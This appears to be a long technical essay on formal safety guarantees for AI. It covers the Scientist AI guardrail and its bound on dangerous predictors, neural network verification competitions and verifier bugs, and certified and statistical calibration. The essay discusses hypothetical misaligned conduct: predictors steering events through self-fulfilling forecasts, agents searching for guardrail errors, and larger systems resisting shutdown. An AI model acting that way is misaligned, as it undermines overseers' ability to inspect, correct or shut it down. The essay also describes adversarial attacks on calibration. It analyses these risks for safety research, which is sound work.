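Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates that telling the user this has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the system declines to answer. The formal rule compares the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in the two cases. If the chance of harm without an answer were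 1%, answering would raise the log-odds by 3.75, and the system would stay silent if that increase reached its threshold.

This guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which averages over theories, whereas the 2024 guardrails search for the most cautious plausible theory. In the three-theory example, the average is 0.102, about half the 0.20 that the 2024 rule gives.

### Training that ignores consequences

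Predictions can change the events they are about. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup player for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To avoid giving a predictor this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require that its training never reward or penalise it for the consequences of its answers. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and any later observations of what its answers led to can enter only the dataset for a later training run. They still allow the predictor to learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on such forecasts.

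Consequence-invariance formalizes this requirement using symmetries, which are ways of shuffling possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if applying any such shuffle to both a question and its context leaves its answer unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. The data lie in the past, so the shuffle doesn't affect them, and the prior is unchanged by definition. Every probability in Bayes' rule therefore stays the same.

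An example from the paper shows how much protection consequence invariance gives. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast sets the actual chance of an upward move, as long as the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the number through its choice of forecasts. Swapping up and down is one of the permitted shuffles, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the number towards 5 from one position must push it equally towards −5 from the mirrored position. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, but it could steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

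A network in training makes errors and will almost certainly not be consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance only of the training process, and they acknowledge that it's hard to confirm from the predictor's answers.

### How close the network comes to the posterior

The accuracy argument assumes that, with more training, $Q$ converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. Bengio and colleagues then prove that overconfident answers become rare. For instance, the share of questions where the network's probability is above 95% but the posterior probability is below 90% shrinks towards zero. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the proof adds little evidence that a real network will behave this way. Since even approximate inference is NP-hard in general, convergence would have to depend on special features of the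 questions or the data.

"Nearly all" also allows rare errors. These matter little to an ordinary user, but an agent whose actions must pass the guardrail may search for them. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their guarantees.

If the network converges and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, the whole system becomes safe in the limit. The second condition can fail because small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose each answer may raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If the increases add up over 1,000 answers, a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the total increase stays acceptable in each deployment.

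### The bound on dangerous predictors

A network may be dangerous before it converges, and the main safety theorem is about this risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

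The two factors are defined by taking all the predictors that random starting weights could give before training and grouping them by loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a group. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training raises the share by at most 1,000 times, then the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes a weighted average over the groups.

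It is hard to show that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

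The independence assumption fits neural networks poorly, though, because one learned error can affect many answers. If one predictor in a thousand underestimated the harm of flattery, that error alone might lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, and the share of predictors approving them all would then be about one in a thousand. According to the paper's appendix, the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

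According to the paper, $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. But training might favour them by accident, for example if a shortcut that lowers the loss also makes the predictor underestimate certain harms. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite. If it were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 1.

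Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Sampling doesn't help much with $R_{\text{shell}}$, because the groups that matter most have low loss, and a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but a failed search wouldn't prove that it is small.

### What the safety argument assumes

The table lists the main steps of the argument and how well each is supported.

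| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite and training reaches only predictors that random starting weights could produce | Proved |
| The hypotheses include a true model of the world | Argued, because they include every model that a program can express |
| The data are informative, and nobody has selected them to steer the predictor | Required; deliberate attacks are out of scope |
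| Software can separate facts from claims | Required; no complete algorithm yet |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning, even on topics where the data contain mostly claims | Argued; testable with paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| The network converges to the posterior on users' questions | Assumed |
| Training ignores consequences | Required by design; hard to confirm from answers |
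| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued; experiments alone could refute it but not confirm it |
| Training doesn't favour dangerous predictors | Argued; testable by checking whether gradients reveal which predictors are dangerous |
| The guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment with the exact posterior | Assumed; needs checking each time |

Even if every step held, the theorem would measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. In the three-theory example, that estimate is 0.102 even if C is true and the real risk is 0.90. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

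They also exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the stronger claim that this kind of training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem shows only that the probability of producing one is small if two unmeasured quantities are small.

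A further objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasons in words, and that the predictor's answers depend on the probabilities of those statements, so a false explanation should raise the loss. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since the network may hold information that never appears in words.

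Scientist AI also changes what a proof about shutdown must cover. The predictor isn't meant to have goals that shutdown would frustrate, but a larger system that uses it may take actions and resist being turned off. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the specified harms include reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. The guardrail would then block actions predicted to have this effect, so its protection would be only as reliable as those predictions.

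## Automated proofs about trained neural networks

The safety argument for Scientist AI depends on facts about a trained network that nobody can calculate, but software can prove simpler facts about a network once training has fixed its weights. Such a proof covers every input in a region, even if the region holds too many inputs to test one by one. A typical example is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives an image the same label if each pixel changes only slightly.

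### Bounding a network's output

Many networks are built from the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Consider a network with two such neurons and one input between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$$

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. Bound propagation calculates a range of values for each neuron, one layer at a time. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5. After ReLU, each lies between 0 and 0.5, so their sum lies between 0 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. The true maximum is 0.5, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time. The calculation does not capture this because it treats the neurons as independent, although both depend on x.

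Splitting the region at 0.5 gives the exact output range, from 0 to 0.5. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron is always 0 and the second is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. The other half works the same way.

A better method keeps track of x by bounding each neuron with a straight line. When z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

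$$0.5(x-0.5)+0.25+0.5(0.5-x)+0.25=0.5$$

The x terms cancel, so this proves the exact maximum without any splitting. Lines don't always give the exact maximum. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example network that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 2, but the best single line above the second neuron gives a bound of 2.5. To get a tighter bound, a verifier can split on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive. The output equals 2x₁ if it is and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so it can't exceed 2 in either case.

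### Branch-and-bound and its worst case

Branch-and-bound automates this process. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and looks for a counterexample. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it splits the region, or splits on whether some neuron is on or off, and tries again on each part. With exact arithmetic and enough time, it always gets an answer for a ReLU network, because the network is a linear function once every neuron is fixed as on or off. But 50 undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion.

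Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with Bayesian networks, the reason is that a network can encode the satisfiability problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems built this way. Each input stands for a logical variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or not B or C", a suitable neuron is

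$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(a+(1-b)+c)\big)$$

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. If an output equals 1 minus the sum of these neurons, it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out values such as 0.5. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0 would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too.

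Most practical problems are easier than this. Many neurons stay on or stay off for every input in a small region around an image, so they don't need to be split into cases. Developers can also train networks to have tight bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes work showing that networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, although the known construction is probably exponentially large.

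### What verifiers can prove

In the annual VNN-COMP competition, verifiers try to prove or refute a given property of a neural network within a time limit. Eight teams entered in 2025, and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

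The networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
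| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A small network whose inputs can vary widely may have more undecided neurons than a huge network in which only one input pixel can change. The competition's vision transformers are tiny because their attention mechanism involves products and exponentials, which are harder to bound than ReLU.

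Even networks trained to be verifiable label more images correctly than a verifier can prove robust. One network in the 2026 competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the images. It ran out of time on 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

All these properties put limits on a network's outputs over a set of inputs. None of them is that a stated probability is right.

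### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it may contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 they recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. One entrant, SobolBox, openly uses sampling to report some properties as proved, though sampling can miss a violation.

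To find such errors systematically, researchers have built problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 206 counterexamples hidden in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using networks designed to be robust by construction. One design subtracts ReLU(s + c) from ReLU(s + b), where b is greater than c. The difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately may compute a negative lower bound, as in the example at the start of this section. Stacking many such pairs makes verification harder without changing the correct answer.

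Five verifiers were given 225 problems in which the network was robust. For 22 of these, the evidence of robustness was a numerical search, not a complete proof. Marabou wrongly reported five networks as not robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT made no false reports but left 32 and 65 problems unsolved, respectively. Many of the errors came from rounding, for instance when the permitted change was 99.9% of the smallest change that would alter the label.

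A more dangerous bug appeared in separate tests on networks that were not robust. To prove that an image of a cat keeps its label, a verifier must rule out every alternative, such as "dog scores higher" and "fox scores higher". One verifier sometimes returned the result for only the last alternative on its list. If "fox" came last, and an attacker could make the network label the cat a dog but not a fox, the verifier could wrongly report that the network was robust. The verifier's developers fixed the bug after Troxell and colleagues reported it.

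Rounding can also invalidate the results of a verifier that has no bugs. Like Certigrad's theorem, many proofs about networks assume exact real numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic the order of operations can change the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs. The competition's organisers now check each counterexample on one fixed software setup, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently on another setup.

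### Checking certificates in Lean

One remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. In the first example above, the certificate could be the two lines. Finding good lines for a large network takes a lot of computation, but it is easy to check that each line lies above its neuron and that the sum stays below 0.6. The verifier could then have bugs, or be written by an AI, without putting the conclusion at risk.

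*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings this check into Lean. It defines the network once, as a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning, and uses that definition to run, train and verify the network. An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can supply a certificate, which Lean checks against the same definition.

This matters because developers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it. If the conversion changes how the network pads the edges of an image, the certificate may be valid for a different network from the one people use. TorchLean also includes a proof that its method for computing gradients is correct for any supported graph whose individual operations have correct derivatives. It still has a trusted base, which includes the fast routines that run on graphics processors. George and colleagues label these routines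 as outside the proof.

### Confidence under attack

The same techniques can bound a network's stated probabilities. A classifier typically turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two labels, the probability of the first exceeds 0.9 exactly when its score is higher than the second's by more than ln 9 (about 2.2). A verifier that bounds the difference between the scores therefore also bounds the probability. But a proof that a network's confidence stays near 0.9 doesn't show that the network is right 90% of the time.

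Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, first showed that an attacker can severely worsen a classifier's calibration without changing its predicted labels. Altering images by at most 2/255 per colour value raised a standard image classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, where calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the attack.

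Their certificate starts with a technique called Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and combines the predictions. For each input, this gives a distance within which the label cannot change and a range $[l_n,u_n]$ for the confidence. (Because the method relies on random samples, its guarantees hold with high probability, not with certainty.) They then calculate the worst possible Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. If $c_n$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one, the worst score over $N$ predictions is

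$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[c_n(1-l_n)^2+(1-c_n)\,u_n^2\Big]$$

An attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of correct predictions and raising the confidence of incorrect ones as far as possible. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions with confidence 0.8 and gets four right, so it is perfectly calibrated on this sample and has a Brier score of 0.16. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst possible score is 0.234.

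The effect on calibration error is greater. Analysts estimate calibration error by grouping predictions of similar confidence into bins, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. The attacker can move the four correct predictions to 0.7 and the incorrect one to 0.9, which puts them in different bins. The gap is now 0.3 in the first bin and 0.9 in the second, so the weighted average rises from 0 to 0.42.

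Finding the worst-case calibration error over many predictions means deciding which bin to move each prediction to and what exact confidence to give it. Emde and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately, so their figure is an estimate, whereas their formula for the worst-case Brier score is exact. They also use these attacks during training, which can improve the certified calibration.

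Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, offer a method for medical images that needs no retraining or smoothing. For bin $k$, with $m$ images, the claimed limit on calibration error after any change of size up to $R$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}+L_kR$$

The first term is the error measured on a labelled sample. The second allows for chance in that sample, with a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. In the third, $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which confidence changes near any image in the bin. With a measured error of 0.03, 500 images, $\alpha = 0.05$, $L_k = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$, the limit is 0.03 + 0.061 + 0.05 = 0.141.

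In tests on new images similar to the sample, the limit held for 90–99% of bins with one family of networks, while the limits from two simpler methods held for less than half. The limit held less often on images that differed from the sample. On those images, it held for 23–57% of bins with another network, ResNet-18, depending on the attack.

The limit isn't a strict guarantee, even for similar images. Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L_k$ from the slope at each image, but confidence may be flat there and change sharply a short distance away. The second term covers random differences between samples but doesn't cover the loss of accuracy when an attack changes a label.

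Both methods need labelled examples to measure how often the network is right, since neither derives calibration from the network's weights. They then bound how much small changes to those inputs can worsen calibration. A badly calibrated network could therefore receive a certificate that an attack won't make its calibration much worse.

### Robustness wherever a network is confident

Local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one chosen input, while global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs, including untested ones. No useful classifier can literally satisfy global robustness, because it must have a boundary between "cat" and "dog", and two almost identical images on either side of that boundary get different labels.

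Anagha Athavale and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using confidence. If a network labels an input with confidence above a threshold, no nearby input may get a different label. In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues found this too strict, even for networks that seem secure, and required the labels to match only if both predictions are confident:

$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon,\;\; \mathrm{conf}(x)>\kappa,\;\; \mathrm{conf}(x')>\kappa\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(x')$$

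With a threshold $\kappa$ of 0.9, a jump from "cat" at 0.95 to "dog" at 0.6 breaks the 2024 rule but not the new one. The new rule makes sense if a person reviews every prediction below the threshold.

To prove a property that compares a network's outputs for two inputs, a verifier has to follow both inputs through the network at once. Bounding each one separately gives bounds that are too loose. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a value between −100 and 100 from one input, and a value at most 0.1 higher from the other. The separate ranges allow the neuron's two outputs to differ by 100. A verifier that tracks the difference directly can prove that they differ by at most 0.1.

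The earlier verifier could handle only about 15 ReLU neurons. The new one handled networks with a layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The tests included a particle classifier used at CERN and a network that recognises human activity from wearable sensors. The core of the method's soundness proof is machine-checked in Isabelle.

This property rules out one sign of bad confidence: confidently giving contradictory labels to two nearly identical inputs. It does not require the labels to be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" with confidence 0.99 satisfies both versions.

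### Networks with a posterior over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, rather than a single value for each weight. The distribution starts as a prior, and training updates it to a posterior. To make a prediction, the model averages the outputs of many networks whose weights are drawn from the posterior. In practice, developers approximate the posterior, for example with variational inference.

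A verifier can apply bound propagation to a range of weights as well as a range of inputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, and an output is safe if it is at least 0.7. The approximate posterior for the weight is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. For every input between 0.9 and 1.1 and every weight between 0.8 and 1.2, the output is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The approximate posterior gives that range of weights a probability of 95.4%, so a network drawn from it has at least a 95.4% probability of being safe for all of those inputs.

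The proof takes the approximate posterior as given. If the exact posterior had a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 77% of the networks drawn from it would be safe. The 95.4% figure would still be correct for the approximation, and the verification would not reveal the difference. Variational inference often produces posteriors that are too narrow.

Explicit Bayesian networks allow a much stronger proof. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%. Each of three independent tests is positive in 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 6, and a negative one multiplies them by 4/9. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, one positive result out of three gives odds of about 0.13, and two give odds of about 1.8. So the posterior exceeds one half exactly when at least two tests are positive, which is the logical formula

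$$(A\wedge B)\vee(A\wedge C)\vee(B\wedge C)$$

A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then answer questions about every possible patient. For example, it can prove that changing a result from negative to positive never changes the diagnosis from "disease" to "no disease". It can also check whether another program's diagnosis ever differs from the one that Bayes' rule gives, because a Bayesian network's tables supply the prior and likelihoods that the specification needs. The formula may become enormous for large networks, as expected from the hardness theorems.

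### Proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, far more than the competition's small vision transformers have. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues investigated whether understanding how a transformer works could shorten proofs about it. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

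The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, which is to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Instead of running every list, we only need to bound how much attention the other numbers can attract and how much they can disturb the output.

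The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that parts of the weights had no simple explanation. Each part may have little effect, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all their errors add up.

Two papers from 2026 apply related ideas to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* replaces a mechanism in the model that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. For a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, the paper proves several properties of the resulting circuit, including that it computes the intended function. The paper states that this does not verify the original model.

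*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the full GPT-2 model's most likely next token stays the same under tiny changes to its internal representation of the text. The method certified 40% of 50 samples at the largest change tested, 0.002. It relies on a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after an attack changed the answer in two certified cases. No certified case failed after that, but this does not prove that the certificates hold, because the researchers chose the factor for passing the available tests.

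It is also unclear what such a certificate means for text. Images change gradually, so the neighbourhood of a photograph contains other realistic photographs. But prompts consist of separate tokens, so a tiny neighbourhood of one prompt's representation may contain no other prompt.

### Bayes' rule as a property of a language model

To verify that a language model updates by Bayes' rule, someone would first have to write that down as a condition on its inputs and outputs. One option is to use the model's own probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the model states in reply to a prompt. Four prompts could ask for the probability of a hypothesis, the probability of some evidence, and the probability of each given the other. The model's answers agree with Bayes' rule if

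$$q(H\mid D)\,q(D)=q(D\mid H)\,q(H)$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a disease, 0.1 to a positive test, and 0.9 to a positive test given the disease. By Bayes' rule, these answers imply a probability of 0.09 for the disease given a positive test. If the model answers 0.5 instead, the left side of P(disease | positive) × P(positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) is 0.05 and the right side is 0.009.

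Verifiers are starting to accept conditions of this form. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's new specification language can describe several runs of the same network, which the old one could not. But a developer does not need a verifier to check a fixed list of prompts. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 pieces of evidence, for example, the developer can run the model on all million pairs.

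A proof would be worth having if it covered every way of putting the question, but those ways are hard to specify. People can report a positive test in countless ways, directly or by implication, in the middle of a long conversation or across several documents. Conditioning applies only when the system learns $D$ and nothing else, but the wording of a real message usually carries further information, such as who wrote it and why. Nobody has a description of the token strings that mean "the test was positive" and nothing more that is comparable to "every pixel within 1/255", which defines the whole region for an image.

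## Statistical guarantees of calibration from data

Calibration depends on what happens in the world, so evidence of it has to come from labelled cases, whose outcomes are known. Samples of such cases also support mathematical guarantees, but these hold only with high probability and only if future cases resemble the sample.

### Two measures of error

Suppose a system has made 40 forecasts, with these results:

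| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the probability a system states and how often the event happens when it states that probability. If $f(X)$ is the forecast for input $X$, and $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

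$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(Y=1\mid f(X))-f(X)\,\big|$$

The gaps in the table are 0.1, 0 and 0.15. The last row contains half the forecasts and the other two contain a quarter each, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.1.

The Brier score averages $(f(X)-Y)^2$, so a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The squared errors of the 40 forecasts add up to 8.4, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. The squared calibration gaps account for 0.014 of this score. The other 0.196 would remain even if the system replaced each stated probability with the frequency in its row.

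A forecaster who always predicted 0.55, the overall frequency, would have an ECE of 0 on these events but a worse Brier score, 0.2475, because the forecasts would not separate likely events from unlikely ones.

### How bins hide error

A neural network may give a slightly different probability for every input, so no single probability comes up often enough to compare with how often the predicted event occurs. Analysts therefore group similar forecasts into bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that, apart from sampling noise, binning never overstates the true calibration error and may greatly understate it. The understatement occurs because forecasts that are too high offset forecasts in the same bin that are too low.

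*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an extreme example of how binning can understate calibration error. An input $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the event happens exactly when $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. The forecast is $0.495+0.01x$. Each forecast value corresponds to a single $x$, for which the event is either certain or impossible, so the ECE is 0.5. If the forecasts are split into two bins at 0.5, the event happens half the time in each bin and the average forecasts are 0.4975 and 0.5025, so the binned error is only 0.0025.

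Kumar and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 photographs. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. (Their measure squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root.)

Using very many bins causes the opposite problem: it inflates the measured error. If a perfectly calibrated system makes forecasts near 0.5 and each bin contains ten of them, chance alone would produce a measured error of about 0.12.

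### What a sample can certify

Suppose a system states the same probability in $n$ independent cases. Let $p$ be the true frequency of the event in such cases and $\hat p$ the frequency in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the frequency to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 cases, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the right-hand side set to 0.05. If a system uses ten different probabilities, and all ten frequencies must be estimated this accurately at once, the same method needs about 30,000 cases for each, or 300,000 in total.

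Bounding the rate of rare failures takes far more data. If a system fails once in a million cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-10^{-6})^n$, which falls to 5% at about three million. So three million cases without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If one failure occurred, showing the same thing would take about 4.7 million cases. The result applies only to the version of the system tested, so the test may have to be repeated after an update.

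A sample can also certify an upper bound on the binned error. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the true binned error is at most the error measured on $n$ cases plus $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.024.

They prove that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for the ECE itself when forecasts vary continuously, unless one assumes more about the data. For example, if a perfectly calibrated system's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, any method that gives valid 95% upper limits on the ECE for every possible source of data must give this system a limit of one third or more at least 95% of the time. More data doesn't help, because no sample can distinguish the real source from an enormous but finite list of cases, each with a fixed outcome. If the data came from such a list, each forecast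 would belong to one case, in which the event always or never happens, and the ECE would be about one third.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gets around this result in one way, deriving an upper limit on the error by assuming that the true frequency doesn't rise and fall too much in total as the forecast increases. Another way is to measure how far a system is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one, a distance that analysts can certify from a sample without that assumption. In the example with the forecast $0.495+0.01x$, this distance is at most 0.0025, because a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

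Some tests can show that a model is miscalibrated but not that it is well calibrated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) fits corrections to a language model's probabilities and measures how much they improve its predictions on new text. The improvement is a lower bound on the model's calibration error. If it is small, the model may be well calibrated, or the corrections may have failed to capture its miscalibration.

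### When recalibration has a guarantee

Developers can adjust a system's probabilities using cases held out from training, instead of certifying the probabilities as they are. Platt scaling and temperature scaling pass every score through a smooth curve with one or two fitted parameters. Histogram binning groups forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among the held-out cases in its bin.

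*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) examines which methods guarantee calibration when all cases are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. It proves that the guaranteed bound on calibration error can shrink to zero with more data only if the system divides its inputs into countably many groups (groups that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and gives each group one probability.

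Platt scaling and temperature scaling don't meet this condition, because they turn different scores into different probabilities. At 95% confidence, any bound on their calibration error that holds for every system and every distribution must be at least 0.225, however large the sample. They may still work well on a particular dataset, but nobody can prove this without further assumptions.

Histogram binning does have a guarantee. Suppose there are $B$ bins, chosen without using the labels in the held-out sample. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the frequency in every bin is within

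$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N}$$

of the truth, where $N$ is the number of held-out cases in the bin and $V$ is the variance of their outcomes. With ten bins, 2,000 cases in each, $\alpha=0.05$ and $V=0.25$ (the largest possible value), this is about 0.05.

However, the system can now state only ten different probabilities. More bins make the forecasts finer but leave fewer cases in each. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by first fitting a smooth curve, then giving each bin the curve's average value in that bin. With 100 bins, this method had about two-thirds of histogram binning's calibration error on one set of photographs and about a fifth on another. Their guarantee is relative to the best curve in the chosen family, so it is weak if all of those curves fit badly.

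### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model forecasts each day's maximum temperature, and its users want a range that contains the actual maximum 90% of the time. They take 19 days that the model didn't train on and sort the model's errors on those days by size. If the 18th smallest error is 3 degrees, the range for the next day is the forecast plus or minus 3 degrees.

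This works because the new day's unknown error and the other 19 are assumed to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely. If no two are the same size, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the other 19 only if its rank is 19 or 20, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

In general, with $n$ held-out cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, the method uses the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. By the same argument,

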